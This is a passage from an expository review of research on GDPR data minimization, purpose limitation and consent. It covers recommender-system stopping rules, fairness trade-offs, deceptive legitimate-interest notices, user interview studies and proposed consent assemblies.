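In the 2020 experiments, the researchers could tell which ratings were unnecessary because they already had them all. A company that wants to avoid collecting data needs to know earlier. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, a paper that Biega co-wrote and that appeared at FAccT in 2022, offer a stopping rule called FIDO. The company starts with some data for training and a separate set for checking predictions, and then repeats three steps:

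1. It collects a batch of ratings, which in the main experiments was 2% of those available.
2. It trains the recommender on samples of different sizes, measures the error each time, and fits a curve to the results.
3. It calculates the slope of the curve at the current amount of data. If another rating would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold, it stops.

The curve relating error to the amount of data is difficult to model because learning usually has three phases. With very little data the model is poor, then it improves steadily, and finally extra data hardly helps. Researchers often assume a single power law, error = a·x^(−b), where x is the number of ratings and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This carries the steady improvement of the middle phase into the last one, so it overestimates the benefit of collecting more data. FIDO instead fits a separate power law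 to each phase and looks for the two points where the slopes differ most.

The team tested this on ratings from MovieLens and Google. In one test with 1,500 Google users, the threshold for stopping was a reduction in squared error of 0.0000002 per rating. At that rate, 100,000 more ratings would reduce the error by 0.02. A program that could see the results for every amount of data would have stopped after collecting 41% of the ratings. FIDO stopped at 42%. Collection stopped at 61% with a single power law, and at 25% with another common curve, which flattens too early.

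FIDO thus finds the stopping point accurately, but the company chooses the threshold. When the researchers raised the minimum improvement to 0.0000005 per rating, the ideal stopping point in the same data fell from 41% to 27%. Which figure counts as "necessary" depends on how much improvement someone decides is enough to justify collecting another rating. The researchers suggest basing the threshold on users' preferences, or making it so small that users would not notice the difference.

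They also tried asking for the most informative ratings first, a technique called active feature acquisition. It often reached the threshold with less data, but it took a large share of that data from a few people. It also worked less well when the initial data left out some users or items, as it would on a site with many newcomers. The researchers therefore recommend collecting ratings at random.

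For about 20% of users in each dataset, recommendations got worse as the system collected more data, partly because the extra ratings did not represent their tastes. FIDO relies on the assumption that more data never hurts, which is roughly true for the average user but not for these users. Shanmugam and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule treats all ratings as equally sensitive and does not stop a dishonest company from choosing a wasteful model.

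### Using old data for something new

A company can comply with data minimization when it collects data and later find another use for that data. Without new consent, it generally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things to consider: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

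In their 2021 article, Biega and Finck suggested one way to compute the link between purposes. If data that improves recommendations of hiking gear also improves recommendations of hiking clothes, the purposes might be compatible. In *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023), Biega tested related ideas on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. Her example was a service that adds a new genre and wants to use people's old ratings to recommend films in it.

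One measure counted how many films two genres share, which needs no personal data. Another measured whether people who liked one genre also tended to like the other. Both produced some sensible results. On the second, drama and romance had a correlation of 0.73, and action and thrillers 0.63. But the first measure gave children's films and animation a score of 0.79, which might lead a service to recommend children's films to adults who enjoy animation. It also scored adventure films and comedies fairly high for people who watch children's films, although some of those films would be unsuitable for a child.

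Biega concludes that a company cannot fully automate the assessment. No particular score makes two purposes legally compatible, and a correlation does not show whether people expected the new use. Computed measures can still support a human decision. To assess sensitivity, for example, a company could test whether its new system makes it easier to predict someone's sexual orientation from their film ratings.

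She also wants companies to make such assessments more often. A new algorithm, a sudden change in who uses a site, or the merging of two datasets can reveal things about people even if the stated purpose stays the same. She proposes monitoring these changes continuously and consulting a data protection specialist when an important one occurs. That would be a large change from current practice. In a public database of GDPR penalties, Biega found only one case that cited Article 6(4), and the company in that case had not made the assessment.

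### The cost to fairness

The 2020 and 2021 papers both raised the possibility that collecting less data would hurt some groups more than others. Sonboli, Li and colleagues, including Biega, examined this in *The trade-off between data minimization and fairness in collaborative filtering* (2024). Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from the ratings of others, so losing data can affect people other than those who provided it. The paper argues that the GDPR, which requires both fairness and data minimization, overlooks possible contradictions between its principles.

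The evidence suggests that the conflict is real, at least for active learning, in which the system chooses which ratings to request. *Data Minimization Could Increase Unfairness!*, Sonboli's poster on the same project, reported unfairness between users as an initial result. Three of the 2024 paper's four authors, all but Biega, then worked with Alva Couch to test deep-learning recommenders. *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some strategies improved performance more than others, depending on the recommender, but all reduced fairness.

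This does not mean all minimization is unfair, since a company can also collect fewer ratings at random. But active learning is an obvious tool for a company that wants good results from little data, and checking average accuracy would not reveal the harm.

### Does less data mean more privacy?

Other researchers have criticised the performance-based approach on two main grounds. The first is that it keeps the same amount of data, k, for everyone, even under Biega's per-user definition, which protects each person's quality of service. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) argue in *What Data is Really Necessary?* that the amount of data needed varies from person to person. If one user needs three ratings and another needs sixty, any common number is too high for the first or too low for the second.

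They instead look for the smallest set of data that preserves a chosen share of each user's own recommendation quality. One of their methods starts with a person's full history and repeatedly removes the item whose removal reduces quality least, until removing any other item would push quality below the target. They found that large reductions were possible, but their size depended on the recommender, the target and the person. They doubt that a universal standard of necessity would be practical. Their approach improves on using the same k for everyone, but a company has to hold the full history before it can decide what to delete.

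The other criticism is more serious because it questions whether minimization achieves what people expect of it. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed as many values as they could from several datasets without making a model much less accurate. They could delete more than 80% of the values in the records of 11,162 bank customers with a 2% drop in accuracy. They then attacked the minimized data. In one attack, they tried to match a person's original record to its minimized version. In another, they tried to fill in the deleted values from general statistics.

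The first attack still succeeded almost every time on images of handwritten digits after most of their methods had cut the data to about a fifth of its original size. The bank records were better protected, but the risk did not always decrease along with the amount of data. The attacker in this test already knew the whole original record, which is close to a worst case, and neither dataset came from a recommender system. Still, a few unusual values can identify someone, and a model's accuracy does not reveal this risk.

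In 2020, Biega and her colleagues used film ratings to calculate how many of a person's films an attacker would need to know to single out their profile. The average was 1.55 films when profiles held up to 100 ratings, and 2.33 when each kept only its seven most widely rated films. Discarding about 90% of the ratings therefore raised the average by less than one film, although a successful attacker would learn about only seven films.

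Biega and colleagues had already replied in part by presenting minimization as part of data protection, which the British regulator defines as "the fair and proper use of information about people", rather than as another definition of privacy. The distinction is reasonable, and collecting less data can be worthwhile for reasons other than privacy. But Biega and Finck also defend minimization as a way to reduce risks such as hacking, and a count of ratings is a poor measure of how well it does that.

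The two approaches can be combined. When Ganesh and colleagues ran the same method five times on the bank data, any two of the resulting datasets had at most about a quarter of their contents in common. Many different small datasets were therefore good enough, and a company could choose one that reveals less. The researchers did this by prioritizing the deletion of values that identify people or help an attacker guess other values. On the digit images, this cut the risk of re-identification by more than half at the same accuracy.

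It also matters when a company minimizes data. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, organizes the research by when data is reduced and which adversary the reduction is meant to stop. Deleting ratings from a database may help against a later thief, but the company has already seen them. Of the methods described here, only FIDO is designed to stop the company from collecting the data.

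None of these methods limits what a company does with a finished model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, argue that purpose limitation should apply to trained models as well as to the data used to train them. Even if a model contains no personal data in the legal sense, its owner can use it on new people in a setting unrelated to the original purpose. A company could train such a model on the smallest adequate dataset and still use it to harm people who never gave the company any data.

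## Consent and data use in practice: web measurement, surveys and interviews

Biega's experiments on data minimization suggest that companies could manage with less data. In Bochum, she and her group have studied two questions those experiments don't answer, which are how companies justify the data they collect and whether users understand what they are agreeing to. The group crawled websites and surveyed and interviewed people. Lin Kyi is first author of most of the resulting papers.

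### Legitimate interest on 10,000 websites

A website that relies on legitimate interest does not need the user's consent. It must tell users what that interest is and that they have the right to object.

In *Investigating Deceptive Design in GDPR’s Legitimate Interest*, Kyi, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) examined websites for deceptive design, meaning interfaces that lead users into decisions that benefit the service, whether or not the designer intended this. The study won the Rodotà Award.

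In May 2022, their program visited 10,000 of the most popular websites from a French internet address. It searched each site's privacy notice for the phrase "legitimate interest", on the first page and one click further in, and flagged 643 sites. The researchers removed sites with non-English notices, sites that had since changed, and sites with the phrase only in their code, which left 474.

Of these notices, 464 let users object, but many had no button for objecting to everything, so users had to switch off each purpose or advertising company separately. Sites had often switched these on in advance. In 201 notices, legitimate interest appeared only after a click. Another 147 had two switches for the same purpose, one for consent and one for legitimate interest. This is legally dubious because each purpose can have only one legal basis. Someone who turns off consent may also not realise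 that the site can still use the data.

All 474 notices used the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard from the advertising association IAB Europe. The framework listed several advertising purposes as legitimate interests, although the researchers argue that advertising requires consent. In February 2022, three months before the crawl, the Belgian data protection authority had found that the framework breached the GDPR. The shared standard spread the same fault across hundreds of sites, but it also lets regulators correct that fault in one place.

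The researchers presume that many more sites rely on legitimate interest without disclosing it. The crawl is weak evidence for this because it connected from France but counted only notices in English, and it did not go beyond the second page.

They then surveyed 400 people living in the EU and analysed 399 of the responses. Each person imagined using one of eight kinds of website, such as a bank or a news site, and rated how comfortable they would be if it used their data for various purposes without permission.

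| Purpose | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Security and debugging | 3.17 |
| Fraud detection and law enforcement | 3.03 |
| Developing and improving products | 2.85 |
| Archiving for research or the public interest | 2.80 |
| Future innovations | 2.47 |
| Analytics | 2.42 |
| Personalized content | 2.07 |
| Personalized advertising | 1.80 |

Even the most popular purpose scored barely above the midpoint, and many sites treated the least popular one as a legitimate interest. People were more comfortable with purposes they thought benefited themselves or other users than with those they thought benefited companies. The survey cannot establish whether seeing a benefit makes people more comfortable or the reverse, since someone who dislikes advertising may also deny benefiting from it.

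Many respondents also misjudged whose interests were involved. When asked whose legitimate interests a website means, 367 chose the company running the site and 255 chose third parties such as advertisers. In the notices that gave this information, almost all the interests belonged to third parties. Another 64 thought the phrase referred to their own interests. When the consent switch was off and the legitimate interest switch was on, 119 did not expect the site to collect their data.

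About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, so older people's views may differ. The comfort questions described the practice as using data without permission and did not mention the balancing of interests or the right to object, which may have lowered the scores.

Some bad notices may come from developers who do not know the law. In *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information*, Kyi, Santos and colleagues (2025) studied how people who build online services look for GDPR advice on Reddit, Stack Overflow and Law Stack Exchange, again focusing on legitimate interest.

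### What people think they are agreeing to

People can only consent to a purpose if they understand it. In *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used*, Kyi, Mhaidli and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 people in the UK and Ireland about six purposes common in privacy notices. They first showed participants only the names of the purposes, and then several descriptions of each from regulators, EU law and companies that supply consent notices.

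None of the participants felt well informed about how websites use data, and few regularly read the notices. Participants always confused "Advertising", which means generic adverts, with "Personalized Advertising". Many suspected that every purpose was secretly about advertising. One participant responded to "Strictly Necessary" by asking, "Necessary for who?" Most thought "Performance" was a better name than "Functionality", which sounded like something the site could not run without.

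The researchers recommend more descriptive names, such as "Non-Personalized Advertising" or "Required by the company". They would replace "Personalized Content" with the specific service, for example personalized video recommendations. Biega and Finck used almost the same wording in their example of a valid purpose, so the specific name is both clearer to users and legally safer.

Participants also wanted to know how long a site would keep their data and how to have it deleted. They liked reassuring statements, but these can mislead. One description said that the site and its partners measured the audience for adverts "without profiling you". According to Kyi and colleagues, this was true of the site but not of the third parties receiving the data.

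More information may not help much, since participants admitted they would probably not read it. The researchers suggest a short table modelled on food nutrition labels, a format that has made privacy policies easier to compare, but they did not test it on consent notices. Their interviews covered only English-language notices and recorded what people said, which may differ from what they click.

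### Letting searchers set the limits

In Biega's 2020 experiments, the company decided how much data was necessary. In *I'm not convinced that they don't collect more than is necessary*, Sharma, Kyi and colleagues (2024) asked users to decide instead. They interviewed 25 people in the EU and UK about search engines after showing them a video explaining data minimization.

Participants judged search results by whether they matched the keywords, came from credible sites, suited their location and offered some variety. A measure of prediction error would not capture several of these criteria. Participants also rated how long a search engine needs to keep different types of data, on a scale where 1 meant not at all, 2 a few days and 6 indefinitely. The average was 1.77 for financial searches and 2.16 for both medical and political ones. By comparison, the default deletion period Google introduced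 in 2020 was 3 or 18 months.

These ratings are guesses about systems that users cannot inspect. Some participants believed that chatbots such as ChatGPT collected less data than search engines because chatbots did not need it. Participants were more willing to let a search engine keep their medical searches if this improved results for others, such as people looking up a rare disease, than if it only improved their own.

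The participants then sketched ways to limit data collection. Ten experts in search, security and data protection each assessed three of the five main ideas.

| Users' idea | Experts' assessment |
|---|---|
| Settings for how much of each type of data to keep, and for how long | Practical |
| Alerts when a search engine collects more than necessary | Useful, but hard to build without a benchmark for "necessary" or access to the company's data flows |
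| Separate searches for oneself and for other people | Technically possible, but could reduce privacy |
| A prompt to turn off data collection for sensitive searches | Practical with existing technology |
| Rewards for sharing data | Gives users a sense of control but does not reduce collection |

Separating searches made for other people from a user's own could backfire because the label gives the search engine more information. A parent who marks a medical query as being for someone else helps the search engine build a profile of their child. One expert preferred to leave all the searches mixed together because the noise offers some protection. Biega's 2017 shared search accounts relied on a similar effect.

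The prompt for sensitive searches also has a problem, because a search engine has to read a query to recognise it as sensitive. One expert proposed checking queries on the user's device instead. Deciding which words are sensitive may be harder. Biega's program for Twitter flagged harmless mentions of gay people.

The experts' own practices suggest another obstacle. All of them counted encryption as data minimization, although it protects data without reducing how much a company holds. A specialist in banking security said search engines had "no technical excuse" for not offering the settings that users wanted, and doubted only their willingness. The researchers did not build any of the designs, and most participants used mainly Google, so the study cannot show how many people would change the settings.

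### Consent, credit and compensation for creative workers

Campaigners often demand consent, credit and compensation (the "3 Cs") for people whose existing work companies use to train generative AI models. The phrase dates from a 2017 campaign to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property.

In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 creative professionals whether consent, credit and compensation would help them. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers; twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. Almost all wanted companies to ask for their consent, and all wanted compensation, although many employees thought their salary was enough while they remained in the job. They disagreed more about credit.

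Each of the three demands could also harm the workers it is meant to protect:

- **Consent** can become a trap if a company asks only once. Almost all participants thought AI was not yet good enough to replace them, and some were willing to share their work for that reason. One programmer said he would be much more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. AI has since become far better at programming, but his employer could still rely on the earlier permission. Employees may also be unable to refuse without risking their jobs.
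- **Credit** can attach a person's name to something they would never have made. One designer worried that a far-right group might generate images from a model trained on his work. Others thought they were too little known for credit to matter, or that it belonged to their employer.
- **Compensation** can make an unwanted use look fair. Several participants did not mind a company training models on their paid work but objected to its using personal projects, whatever it paid. A salary also ends when the job does, while the company can go on profiting from the model.

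The researchers recommend that companies ask workers for consent again as the technology changes and do not penalise those who refuse. They also propose standard contracts that set royalties, and collective consent through bodies such as works councils, which represent employees in some European countries. But they say a company should not have to remove work from models it has already trained if a worker later refuses. Workers could then prevent new uses of their work, but a model already trained on it could still compete with them.

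The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelance platform Fiverr. Participants were under 29 on average, and few belonged to a union. The interviews are more useful for identifying how the 3 Cs can go wrong than for estimating how often this happens.

### Sharing sensitive data to detect bias

Sometimes people need a company to use more sensitive data about them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of hiring software to check it for bias. To find out whether a program rejects one ethnic group more often than another, an auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. Asking for consent may not solve this, because applicants may not feel free to refuse a potential employer.

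One solution is multi-party computation, in which software splits each answer into two coded parts and stores each part with a different organisation. The organisations can jointly calculate a statistic, such as the gap in interview rates between two groups, without either one seeing anyone's answer.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting an applicant's answer x into two parts, x + r and x − r, where r is a random number. The hiring company stores one part and a third party stores the other. The two parts average to x, but the organisations compute with x only in protected form. The third party also creates the two parts, so applicants have to trust it not to keep the original answer.

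The researchers surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe to find out whether they would take part in such an audit. Each person chose five times between two hypothetical schemes, with the option of rejecting both. The schemes varied in seven features, including the goal of the audit, the data collected, the method of protection and a payment of nothing, $1 or $5. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much people liked each option and then calculated the importance of each feature:

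importance = (score of its best-liked option − score of its least-liked option) ÷ (the sum of these gaps for all seven features)

When asked to rank the features directly, participants put the type of data and the method of protection near the top, but when choosing between schemes, they paid more attention to the goal and the payment. This resembles the common finding that people say they care about privacy but act otherwise, although these choices were hypothetical.

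People preferred storing data in two places to relying on anonymization and encryption alone, and they trusted research centres more than companies. More surprisingly, they were more willing to take part when a scheme asked for more data, or used the data to develop the hiring software as well as test it. He and colleagues suggest that people thought their data would then do more good. That would be reasonable, because age and gender alone can show who applied, but an auditor also needs hiring decisions to see who got the jobs, and qualifications to see whether equally qualified people had equal chances. In the GDPR's terms, a smaller dataset might not be adequate for the purpose.

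The importance scores depend on which options the researchers offered. A payment of $50 would probably have made money look more important. The high score for the goal may partly reflect views about merit, because one of the three goals was to select the most qualified candidates. The researchers included it for comparison with two definitions of fairness. Participants also didn't hand over real data. In a real audit, if members of one ethnic group were less willing to take part, the measured gap between groups could be wrong even if the computation protected everyone's answers perfectly.

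### Deciding together: consent assemblies

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that better notices cannot fix the problems with individual consent, for three main reasons. Most people cannot make an informed decision every time a website asks, and some, such as young children, may be unable to make one. One person's data often reveals something about others, as when somebody shares a group chat. And in many situations there is no practical way to ask, such as when a camera films a street or a company reuses old data to train an AI model. In earlier research by Kyi, practitioners said that when they could not get consent for data they already had, they often turned to another legal basis.

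The researchers also reject several technical fixes. A browser setting such as Global Privacy Control lets people refuse tracking once for all sites, but Chrome and Safari do not offer it, and it applies the same choice to a bank and a news site. Software that predicts each user's privacy choices would need a lot of personal data. Both approaches still treat consent as an individual matter.

They propose that a consent assembly should decide for everyone affected. Organisers would select members at random, but so that the group resembled the wider population in characteristics such as gender, education and income. Members would learn about the planned use of data from several sides, including those with a stake in it, discuss it together, and then decide whether to consent and on what conditions. The model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used to consider same-sex marriage and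 abortion.

Consent assemblies are a speculative design that nobody has tried. The paper imagines two uses and works backwards to what would have to change first. In one, assemblies replace website consent notices. In the other, an assembly decides whether a company may train generative AI on people's data. The second suits the idea well because a training set can include data that millions of people gave for other reasons, and it is hard to trace where each piece came from. An assembly could also set conditions that no individual could negotiate, such as the time limits and payments that the creative workers wanted.

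One objection is that a consent assembly would lack legitimacy, because it would itself decide for people who had neither chosen its members nor heard the evidence. Citizens' assemblies usually make recommendations, and elected politicians or voters then decide. In Ireland, for example, the whole electorate voted on same-sex marriage and abortion in referendums. A consent assembly's organisers would also have a lot of influence, since they would choose the question and the experts, and a company with billions at stake would have reason to lobby them.

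It is harder to decide how to treat dissenters. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person whose data it is, so a vote by others could not replace it without a change in the law. Kyi and colleagues themselves cite a World Economic Forum report for the view that people should be able to negotiate or opt out, and to change their minds later. If an assembly's decision bound everyone, a writer who objected to AI training would lose even the weak right to refuse that she has now. If she could opt out, somebody would have to tell her about the decision and record her choice, which would bring back some of the notices that assemblies are supposed to replace.

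The best reply is that one person's refusal achieves little today. A company can train its model without one writer's novels and can learn about a person from their friends' data. If an assembly refused, its decision would protect everyone, including people who would have refused on their own. If it agreed, an opt-out would still be useful for people with unusual reasons to worry, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner, because a randomly chosen group might overlook their interests.
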